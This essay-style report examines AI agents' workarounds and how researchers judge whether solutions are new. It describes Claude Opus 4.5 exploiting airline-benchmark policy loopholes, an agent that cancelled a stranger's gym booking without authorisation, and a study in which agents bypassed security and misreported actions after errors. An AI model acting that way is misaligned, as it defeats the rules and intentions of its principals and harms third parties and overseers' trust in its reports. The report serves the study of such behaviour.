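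The test is the airline part of τ²-bench, from the company Sierra. The agent plays a customer-service worker with a written policy and tools for looking up, booking, changing and cancelling reservations. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's runs, plays the passenger. At the end, a program compares the airline's records with the records a stored answer would have produced.

Everything works here, and the obstacle is a rule, whereas in most of the earlier cases something had broken or gone missing. The booking software doesn't check whether the policy allows a change, so it would carry out a forbidden one. The policy includes a warning about this, so the agent alone is responsible for following the rules.

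### Two permitted steps

The policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) says that "basic economy flights cannot be modified". A few lines later, under cabin changes, it adds that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights".

In one task, three people have basic economy tickets from Newark to Los Angeles with a stop in Miami, and they want a nonstop flight on the same day. One way to get it involves an upgrade.

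1. The agent can't change the flights directly, because of the first clause.
2. It upgrades all three passengers to economy on their existing flights. The policy allows this if nobody has flown any part of the trip yet, every flight has the same cabin, and the passengers pay any difference in price.
3. It moves them to the nonstop flight. Reservations other than basic economy can change flights as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same, which they do.
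4. If the passengers like, it moves them back down to basic economy on the new flight. The cabin clause covers all reservations, and the airline refunds the difference.

Only the third step is open to dispute, because the policy doesn't settle whether a ticket sold as basic economy still counts as basic economy after the cabin changes. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the policy clause by clause for the travel-technology company Amadeus and found a second ambiguity in the words "without changing the flights". The phrase may forbid a cabin change for anyone whose flights are also changing, or it may only mean that passengers can change cabins without changing flights. The second step is allowed on both readings, since the flights stay the same at that point.

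This is a recombination in the sense used earlier. The agent's instructions include both steps, but nothing in them suggests doing one for the sake of the other.

Opus 4.5 also cancelled bookings and made new ones, reasoning that this isn't a modification. The policy's wording supports this second route less well. It allows a cancellation if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or the passenger has insurance that covers the reason. Someone who booked a basic economy ticket last week without insurance meets none of these conditions. Cao notes that the list might govern only refunds, in which case the passenger could still cancel but would lose the money. Anthropic doesn't report whether the bookings that Opus 4.5 cancelled met any of the conditions. If they didn't, and the list does govern cancellations, Opus 4.5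 broke the cancellation rule to avoid breaking the rule on modifications.

### How much the loopholes cost

According to Anthropic, the grading required outright refusal, so both routes lowered the score. The company then corrected the airline tasks and ran three of its models on both versions.

| Airline tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 70% | 63% |
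| Corrected | 87.8% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Gain in points | 17.7 | 7.4 | 14.9 |

(A footnote in the same document gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%, without explaining the difference.)

The loopholes that Opus 4.5 found probably account for less than half of the 17.7 points it gained from the corrections. The corrections also dealt with other kinds of fault in the tasks and the marking. Opus 4.1 gained nearly as much, although Anthropic describes the loopholes as something it saw in Opus 4.5.

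The airline tasks had many other faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench, the predecessor of this test, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, and requests about dates that have already passed. Sierra has since adopted many fixes from outside the company in a revised version, τ³-bench. Cao counted 29 changed airline tasks in it, and Sierra classifies four of those changes as preventing loopholes. Each task is worth two points, so those four could account for at most eight points of the gain. Anthropic's corrected version may differ from Sierra's, but the loopholes would have to affect many more than four tasks to explain the whole gain.

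Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

### Had the authors missed it?

Whoever wrote the answer key for the Newark passengers knew about the upgrade route and thought it was allowed. That key, which was already in the test in June 2025, requires the agent to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. But for a passenger with a family emergency, whose request raises the same question, the key requires a refusal.

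Cao ran three models four times on each task. The table shows how often they matched the answer key on the four tasks that depend on one of the two routes.

| What the passenger wants | What the key requires | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different destination on the return leg | Refuse and hand over to a person | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Nonstop flights to a different New York airport | Change the flights | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
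| A nonstop flight from Newark | Upgrade, then change | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| A refund or a new date after a family emergency | Refuse | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

All three models found the upgrade route for the Newark passengers, so the idea wasn't unique to Claude. They scored badly for other reasons. Kimi treated the ban on changes as still applying after the upgrade, and declined the request. Each model also had one run in which it changed the cabin and the flights in a single call, and the program gave that run no credit.

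The Newark passenger hints at the route by saying, if his basic ticket is the problem, that he would pay for economy. On Boden's view, this kind of help reduces the credit for an idea. The passenger with the emergency gives no such hint, and in that case GPT-5 and Kimi each took the upgrade route in one run out of four, while Mistral never raised it. These models can evidently find the route without a hint, but they are far from doing so routinely. Anthropic gives no rate for Opus 4.5 and says only that the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during testing.

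A low score on such tasks doesn't mean a model bends rules either. Cao identified seven airline tasks with an ambiguous policy, and GPT-5 failed 19 of its 28 runs on them. Eight of those failures were on two tasks about delay compensation, which GPT-5 mostly refused because it applied the policy more strictly than the answer key.

Sierra's revision kept the policy but changed what the passengers say. The Newark passenger now asks for the upgrade and then the change, and the passenger with the emergency refuses any upgrade. This makes the grading fairer, but the tasks no longer test whether an agent can think of the route itself.

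### Had travellers used it?

Travellers have long cancelled and rebooked flights. According to NerdWallet's consumer guide *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin*, United doesn't allow changes to its basic fare without cancellation, but gives a partial credit to those who cancel.

Published advice to upgrade a basic ticket in order to change it is harder to find. Real airlines have rules much like the test's two clauses. On its *Basic Economy* page, American Airlines lists these fares as non-changeable unless the fare rules say otherwise, and offers paid cabin upgrades from 24 hours before departure. But paying for a better seat doesn't necessarily change the fare rules, so a real upgrade may not make the ticket changeable as it does in the test.

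The best sign that people knew of it comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he comments on both of Anthropic's loopholes and recalls that human service workers have done "these things" for him "in these exact situations". This is one person's recollection, and he doesn't say which route they used.

Cancelling and rebooking was not a new idea, and the upgrade route was already known at least to a test author, who had written it into an answer key. Neither route appeared in the agent's instructions. It is unknown whether Opus 4.5's training data included the upgrade route. The two clauses had been public since *τ-bench* (2024) appeared in June of that year, and the model's training data from the web runs to May 2025. But that data could have included both clauses without including any text that combined them.

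### The letter and the purpose

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, presents the behaviour as a sign that the model has become too capable for the test. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company calls it the kind of "creative problem solving" that its customers had praised, but concedes that in other contexts a similar workaround could count as reward hacking, where a model satisfies the wording of a rule or objective in a way nobody intended. The system card describes the model as helpful and careful in reading the policy, but also describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

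Anthropic suspects that empathy drove the behaviour, because the model's written reasoning included remarks such as "This is heartbreaking" about a passenger with a death in the family. Such remarks are weak evidence of why the model acted, and the published example of the upgrade route contains none, only excitement at having found something "within policy".

Mowshowitz thinks a good agent should behave this way. He would expect a human service worker who thought of the upgrade to offer it, and he thinks the airline can fix the rule if it objects. He would change his mind if the airline had told the agent to respect the spirit of its policy. When he asked several models, Opus 4.5's answer leaned towards helping the passenger, while the answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline.

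Whether the workaround defeats the ban on changing basic economy flights depends largely on the ban's purpose, which the policy doesn't state. Airlines generally sell inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who may need to change their plans will pay more for a flexible one. If that is the purpose here, a passenger who upgrades to economy and then changes flights has still paid for flexibility, only later than usual, and the airline loses little. A passenger who also takes the optional fourth step, going back to basic economy and collecting the refund, gets the flexibility for nothing. Only this second version clearly defeats the rule, though Anthropic treats both as one loophole.

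There is also reason to doubt the literal reading. Cao points out that the policy lets passengers cancel a business-class flight but doesn't specify whether an upgraded ticket counts as business class. If an upgrade gives a ticket all the rights of its new cabin, anyone with a basic ticket could upgrade to business class, cancel, and get a full refund, which an airline is unlikely to have intended. The nursing-home staff who split up a blocked dose did something similar.

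Anthropic reports that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated more explicitly that the aim was to stop every path to a modification, not just the direct one. The company gives no figures, but the result suggests that Opus 4.5 was acting on its reading of the policy rather than trying to help passengers regardless of what the airline wanted. However, the experiment only shows that the model respects a purpose when somebody has written it down, and nobody had written down the purpose of the read-only folder.

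Cao suggests a different sentence, forbidding the agent to propose an upgrade as a step towards a restricted change unless the passenger explicitly requests it. That would make the answer keys consistent. It would also mean that only passengers who already know to ask for the upgrade could get a restricted flight changed.

### The gym class

The upgrade route involves only the passenger and the airline. In August 2026, ABC News reported a case from Australia that involved a third party.

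The user, who worked for a company that sells AI products, wanted an agent to book gym classes that tended to fill up quickly. According to Willison (2026), he was using OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent soon reported that it could reserve places well before bookings were supposed to open. The user was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) stresses that he didn't ask it to remove anyone, but the agent cancelled the place of the person first in line.

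The agent described the cancellation as a test of whether the system would allow it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the agent's message telling the user that the cancellation "actually went through" and that he was now third. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) recounts that when the user told the agent to undo the cancellation, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

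Of the four conditions for a good workaround set out at the start, the cancellation met only one, feasibility. It moved the user up one place when he wanted the top, nobody had authorised it, and it took a place from a stranger that the agent couldn't restore, though the agent reported straight away what it had done. The gym's agent had found only that nothing stopped it, whereas Opus 4.5 had found wording in the airline's policy that arguably permitted each of its steps.

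Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. The case fits that description imperfectly, because the passengers got what they intended and it was the airline's intention that the agent may have frustrated.

Better checks in the software would have prevented the cancellation, and such checks can also make ambiguous rules harmless. Cao also audited τ²-bench's 114 tasks about a shop. The shop's policy has two gaps, but no run exploited them, because changing an order also changes its status, and the software then rejects further changes.

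The gym case drew attention partly because it came to light amid more serious disclosures about agents exceeding their authorised scope (Axios, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, 2026).

### Harm after ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents respond harmfully to everyday errors, such as a missing file, a dead link or a refused permission, during simple tasks. Nobody was trying to trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent took at least one action the researchers rated moderately or seriously harmful, and those runs averaged two such actions. Most runs used GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, with smaller numbers for Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.8.

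The researchers sorted the harm into five kinds:

- searching through files or websites that had nothing to do with the task;
- giving the user a false or unsupported account of the result;
- contacting outsiders without permission;
- weakening or getting around security protections;
- reaching or revealing private information.

Agents mentioned only about half of these actions in their final reports to the user. They left out 41% of even the successful ones, so the gym agent's frankness wasn't typical.

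The errors seem to have triggered the behaviour. In 406 successful runs of the same tasks without an error, the same grading method found only one moderately severe action and no serious ones. More reasoning before acting didn't reduce the rate, and some kinds of harm were more common in larger and newer GPT models.

The 64.9% doesn't estimate how often agents do damage at work, because it includes actions that an agent planned or attempted without success, and many of the tasks had no legitimate solution, since the file didn't exist or the agent had no right to open it. A language model graded the runs, though experts who checked a sample of its labels agreed with it 96.5% of the time. A second model agreed with the first in 82% of cases on whether a run contained any harmful behaviour.

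Some of the actions would be reasonable with the user's approval. Many people would write to a website's owner to ask for a missing file, and doing so becomes a problem mainly when an agent does it in someone's name without their permission.

Runs with harmful behaviour were longer on average than other runs that met an error, so Jha and colleagues considered stopping any run that had taken far more steps than its task normally needs. Their preliminary analysis suggests that this would prevent some of the harm but also stop many agents that would have completed the task.

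## How to tell whether a solution was already written down

Nobody can say for certain whether Claude Opus 4.5 had read about the airline upgrade before using it. An old forum post describing the trick would prove that someone had written it down, but we couldn't rule that out however many searches found nothing.

Outsiders can rarely search a language model's training data. When the data are public, a keyword search misses texts that express the same idea in different words, and a match doesn't prove that the model drew on that text.

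Researchers have tried four ways to tell whether a solution was already written down. They search public training data, disguise familiar tools, build environments that didn't exist when training ended, or set problems that nobody is known to have solved. Only the last method gives much evidence that nobody had the idea before.

### Searching the training data

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, studied OLMo and Pythia, two families of models with public training text. The models completed stories, wrote lines of poetry and answered 250 of the MacGyver problems about household objects. The team divided each answer into overlapping sequences of four, five or six words and looked up every sequence in an index of the training text. An answer's originality, *o*, is the share of its sequences that don't appear there. GPT-4o rated each answer's quality, which the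 team rescaled to a number *q* between 0 and 1. The formula combines the two:

novelty = 2*oq* / (*o* + *q*).

The score is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is high only when both are high. Gibberish with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0 gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A good answer copied word for word also gets 0, because its originality is 0.

For example, OLMo-7B-Instruct's answers to the MacGyver problems averaged 0.559 for originality, measured with five-word sequences, and 0.620 for quality. The harmonic mean of these averages is 2 × 0.559 × 0.620 / (0.559 + 0.620), or about 0.59. The published average is 0.56, probably because the team calculated the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging. The reference solutions supplied with the problems scored 0.73, with much higher quality (0.908) but only slightly higher originality (0.601).

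The result depends heavily on the length of the sequences. The same OLMo answers score 0.297 for originality with four-word sequences and 0.781 with six-word ones, and nothing about workarounds justifies choosing a particular length.

A more basic problem is that new wording can express an old idea. Suppose the training data include "use a wine bottle as a rolling pin", and a model writes "lay the empty Merlot on its side and push it over the pastry". The model has copied no sequence of words from that sentence, but the idea is the same. Conversely, "leave the report on the print server" is made of ordinary office phrases, so it could score low for novelty even if nobody had thought of doing it.

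In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched the training data by meaning instead. Their program converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It retrieves the 100 passages closest to the model's answer and compares them with the answer in more detail. It then divides the highest similarity by the typical similarity for human writing from outside the training data. A score of 1 means the answer is about as close to the training data as a person's writing would be, and a lower score means it is more novel.

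One of the team's examples is the question of what happens if you swallow gum. A base model, which has had no training in following instructions, answered that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88. The version trained to follow instructions warned that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51. The team counts both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that gum passes through. The second answer may be more novel partly because it is less accurate.

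Searching by meaning can also return false matches for a workaround and miss real ones. Instructions for clearing a print queue are close in meaning to the print-server trick but don't contain it. A general remark that any device that keeps copies can store a file contains the idea but looks quite different. Davydov and colleagues present the scores as a way to compare models and advise against using them to decide whether a particular output came from the training data. The largest model they tested had 1.7 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can run either kind of search on the full training data of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

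### Disguising the tools

Researchers who can't see what a model has read can try to make that reading less useful. *Hell or High Water* did this by numbering its functions, which hid what each one was for. *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026), a short workshop paper, applies the idea to a tool that the agent has to build.

The agent faces eight locked doors and has 36 actions in which to open them all. It can examine things, combine two parts, or use an item on a door. There are two ways to succeed:

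1. Each time the agent examines a door, it gets a key to a random door, often one it already has. Collecting all eight keys takes 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) examinations on average, or about 22. Opening the doors takes eight more actions, for a total of about 30.
2. Examining a door also yields a part. There are three kinds of part, and one of the three possible pairs combines into a machine that produces the right key for any door. With the machine, an agent can finish in about 17 actions.

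The parts and the machine get random new names in every game. A model might guess what a part called "gear" goes with, but it has no associations with an invented name like "velk". The doors and keys keep clear labels, so the slow method is always apparent.

Five models played the same eight games.

| Model | Opened all the doors | Built the machine | Wasted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 22% |
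| GPT-5 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 37% |

Every agent that built the machine used it, but some ran out of actions before opening all the doors. Gemini built it most often but tied for last. Klein-Seetharaman concludes that building a tool and using it efficiently are separate abilities. That is plausible, though eight games per model are too few to rank the models. The pilot also didn't include a version with ordinary names, so it can't show how much the disguise mattered.

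Disguising a tool with a made-up name removes knowledge that an improviser needs. Someone who flattens dough with a wine bottle has to know that the bottle is round and rigid. If the bottle is called a "velk", the agent can't use that knowledge and has to try the velk to find out what it does. The test then measures how well an agent learns to use an unfamiliar tool rather than whether it can find a new use for a familiar one. A tester could list the velk's properties, but a model might then recognise the bottle from the description. Random names also don't hide the overall pattern of a solution, and combining parts into a useful machine is a common pattern in games.

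### Worlds newer than the model

A world built after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. The designer has to invent the world, keep it private, and check that it is newer than the model's data. Agents have had mixed results in such worlds, as in the games with hidden rules.

Testing an agent in a newly invented world rules out memorised solutions to that world. The main weakness of this test is that the world can still contain familiar ideas. Nobody has described a newly designed game, but if it has moving platforms and coloured keys, thousands of texts explain how those usually work. When Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a private puzzle before making a move, it was probably recognising common mechanics.

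A solution's publication date is also imperfect evidence of whether a model has seen it. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematics problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. A model whose training ended before then can't have read the solutions. But the published solutions to 55 of the problems credit an AI system, usually one from OpenAI, with the key mathematics. Yao and colleagues argue that a model from the same line as that system has in effect already seen the solution, so they exclude those problems for that model.

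Answers can also leak through the test materials. At least 35 of the files the team took its problem statements from also contained the answer, and the team rewrote comments that gave hints in 47 of its own files.

The team tested seven agents on 40 of the solved problems. The best result was 7 solved without access to the literature and 27 with access to the live web, but the agents with web access had nearly always fetched the published solution first. Similarly, an office agent that can search the web may have looked up its solution online, even if that solution is absent from its instructions and training data.

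### Problems listed as open

An open problem should have no solution to look up, but a problem may be listed as open only because the person keeping the list hasn't heard of its solution.

Many of the examples come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems in papers and conversations. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved, so in 2023 he began collecting them on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke more accurately describe the work as locating published solutions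 to ten problems that the website didn't mark as solved.

GPT-5's search was useful and didn't have to mislead anyone. It is harder to judge cases where a model produces its own proof and an earlier solution turns up later. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems. The mathematician Shurui Liu reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that one of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. This doesn't show whether the model had seen the old solution in training or worked out the answer itself.

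Sometimes a model proves a known result with a new argument. Earlier proofs of Erdős problem 281 may have influenced GPT-5.2 Pro, but the mathematician Terence Tao called its proof "rather different", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

A public register of AI work on Erdős problems gives a rough idea of how often a seemingly new solution turns out to have been written down already. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the register lists about 60 contributions that involved little human help and have no known counterpart in the literature. For about 25 others, somebody found comparable work only afterwards. So similar work already existed in nearly three out of ten cases that might have looked new at the time, and the true share may be higher, since more old papers may still turn up. The same survey describes a study of 700 problems in which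 AI produced five seemingly new solutions and eight to problems that had already been solved.

This is partly because many of these problems were obscure. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao warns that a problem can stay on a list for fifty years because hardly anyone has tried it. Few people will have searched the literature for such a problem either.

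Unpublished work is even harder to trace. In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems. According to Liu, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A search of published papers could not confirm this or rule it out.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made a stricter test with Bloom, called *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures he considered especially difficult and interesting from the 652 problems still open on his website. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians have given most of these problems a great deal of attention, so they are much less likely than obscure problems to have an overlooked solution.

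The agent gets a conjecture written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It has one attempt, 72 hours and a $300 budget to prove the conjecture or its negation. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement without adding assumptions.

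Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture (number 1) in the same run, but that attempt doesn't count because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

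Epoch spent over $220,000 on further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. These attempts brought the number of solved problems to five. The last column below gives Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression of how many different arguments Astra found.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
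| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

The arguments for problems 74 and 126 varied, which is further evidence against copying. A model that had memorised a proof would probably reproduce the same one each time.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems as solved by people and AI systems by 29 October 2026. This count isn't a benchmark score, because it includes work done outside Epoch's time and cost limits. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Liu reports that three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error and fourteen were revised.

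These solutions will eventually enter the training data of later models, so Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. The first solution appeared after June 2026, and as of late October, no model Epoch had evaluated had a published cutoff later than that month.

### How much of a new proof is new?

A Lean check establishes that a proof is correct, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Working out how much of the proof is original is a separate task. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed.

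Astra's proof of the conjecture in problem 548 is a good example. The conjecture concerns a network of *n* points, some of which are joined by lines. It says that if the network has more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines, where *k* is at most *n*, then it must contain every connected pattern of *k* points that has no loops.

1. Put all the points in some order, and mark one of the later points that is joined to the first. With *m* lines in the network, there are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways to do this.
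2. Suppose the network doesn't contain the pattern. A second way of counting then shows that the number of ways is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!.
3. So 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!, which means that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A network with more lines than that must contain the pattern.

Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique, and the difficult part is in step 2. The conjecture dates from 1962 and no full proof was known, so the argument appears to be new, although the ideas it uses are much older.

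Other proofs connect established fields. For problem 1196, GPT-5.4 Pro used a link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes that Tao said nobody had described before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. If the proof were classified like a workaround, it would be a recombination, though a much harder one than combining two pages of office documentation.

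In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Liu, the proof consists of a short note and reportedly about 17 million lines of Lean. If it holds up, probably nobody will think it came from an old paper, but mathematicians may need a long time to work out which of its ideas are new.

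### From proofs to blocked procedures

A proof of a well-studied open problem is probably the strongest evidence available that an agent has done something nobody had written down. Specialists have looked for a solution, so they would probably know if one had been published. The proof also has to be correct, so an odd but wrong answer wouldn't count.

It is much weaker evidence of what the agent would do with the read-only folder. An agent working on an Erdős problem knows that it has no standard procedure to follow. It doesn't have to notice that something has gone wrong or work out what, as agents often failed to do on the altered computer tasks. The goal is exact, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether "a file in this folder" really means "the accountant can open the report". It can check its ideas in Lean as often as its budget allows, and a bad idea harms nobody. Any valid proof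 is acceptable, whereas an office agent may find a working method that it isn't authorized to use.

Failure on these problems is equally hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68, but it did slightly better than Astra on the private WITNESS games. Someone who can't settle a conjecture from 1962 may still think of using the print server, and most useful office workarounds don't have to be new to the world.

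The records of the attempts may be more informative than the proofs, because an agent is likely to run into many dead ends during 15 hours of work. Epoch has published full transcripts of some of Astra's successful attempts. Researchers could use them to see whether, when an approach failed, the agent kept adjusting the same argument or switched to a different principle.

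## Testing whether a new action is worth taking

An agent in an office can rarely check an idea the way Lean checks a proof, so it has to choose an idea before it knows which ones work. If a test records only the result, we can't tell whether the agent never thought of the print server or thought of it and chose something worse.

To propose a new action, an agent must know what the available things can do and be ready to combine them. To choose a good one, it must predict what each action would cause and understand what the rules allow. Models differ in which of the two they do worse. In the escape rooms, Park and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B named many possibilities but kept acting on variations of one mechanism, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick considered few possibilities. In the zombie scenario, the agent can learn from a journal that fire once cleared the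 door. GPT-5.4 tried a fire extinguisher on the crowd and never proposed making a firebomb from the bottle, solvent and cloth it had found. Claude looked at all three items but didn't combine them either.

Recognising a good action is easier than arriving at one. SafeActBench, a test by Lin and colleagues, includes 86 cases in which the model only has to allow, block or defer a given action. Claude Opus 5 got 97.7% of these right in Claude Code. When it had to gather the evidence and carry out a single action itself, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. GLM-5.2 also scored 97.7% on the first kind of case, but only 32.1% on the second.

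### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The best evidence about choosing new actions comes from scientific research, where people have rated ideas and then carried them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, used ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by human experts and the rest generated by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already scored all of them as proposals.

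The team then assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, 19 of whom got a human idea and 24 an AI one. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
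|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. The AI ideas started ahead and finished slightly behind, although with 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't establish that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

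Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once there were results, one reviewer saw that an elaborate scheme for empathetic replies did little better than simply prompting for empathy. Others noticed missing comparisons or methods that needed a lot of computing. Some AI proposals were impractical. Six called for human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

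The drop in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment can't make an idea less new. Stricter reviewers can't be the whole explanation, since the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Perhaps a full write-up makes it easier to see how much a method resembles earlier work, or perhaps people rate ideas as more novel when they sound likely to succeed. Either way, a novelty rating for an untested proposal seems less reliable than it looks.

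Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model might propose better experiments. A workaround also usually takes much less effort to try than a research idea, so trying it is the obvious way to find out whether it works. That is safe only when the agent can undo the result, which the gym agent could not do.

### Picking the winner in advance

If trying every idea is too slow or too risky, the agent has to predict which ones will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding related papers. A system built for this task chose correctly 63.6% of the time.

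Models may have improved since. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites studies in which models beat chance, and sets a harder task, predicting the actual score for each of 288 ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas with known winners to train small models to pick the better idea.

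Choosing well matters more when an agent generates many proposals. Suppose each proposal has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. With eight proposals, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, but an agent that picks one at random still succeeds only 20% of the time. If it instead runs a knockout of paired comparisons and prefers a working proposal to a failing one 63.6% of the time, it ends up with a working proposal in about 35% of tasks, so it still loses most of the benefit of the extra proposals.

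Real proposals are rarely independent either. If one way of levering open a rusty gate fails, seven others probably will too, so generating more of them helps far less than calculated. The number of proposals is therefore not very informative without the number of different mechanisms they use.

### How far to trust a model judge

Testing ideas by running them takes a lot of resources, so researchers often have a model judge them instead. They usually check the judge by showing it and people the same pairs of ideas and measuring how often both prefer the same one. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

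When comparing actions in the escape rooms, the judge used by Park and colleagues agreed with people on 77% of pairs for originality and 90% for groundedness. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 matched people's verdicts on the originality of research proposals in 43 of 60 comparisons, or about 72%. Groundedness is the closest of these criteria to feasibility, but an action that can't work would still score well if the reason given for it were convincing.

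People also disagree about such things. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed only 58% of the time, while the model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The paper presents these results as support for the judge. They could equally mean that the question is too subjective for anyone's answer to be strong evidence, and ten pairs is a very small sample.

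In a larger study, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers. Models received the same background and wrote five questions of their own. Model judges rated these as highly novel and tended to prefer them to the original question, but human experts preferred the original.

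Some of the judges' preference for the models' questions comes from the scoring, because a model wins if the best of its five questions beats the single question from the paper. If all six were equally good and the judge ranked them at random, the model would win five times out of six. The scoring doesn't explain why experts comparing the same questions came to the opposite conclusion, though some of them may have recognised the papers' questions, since the papers were well cited.

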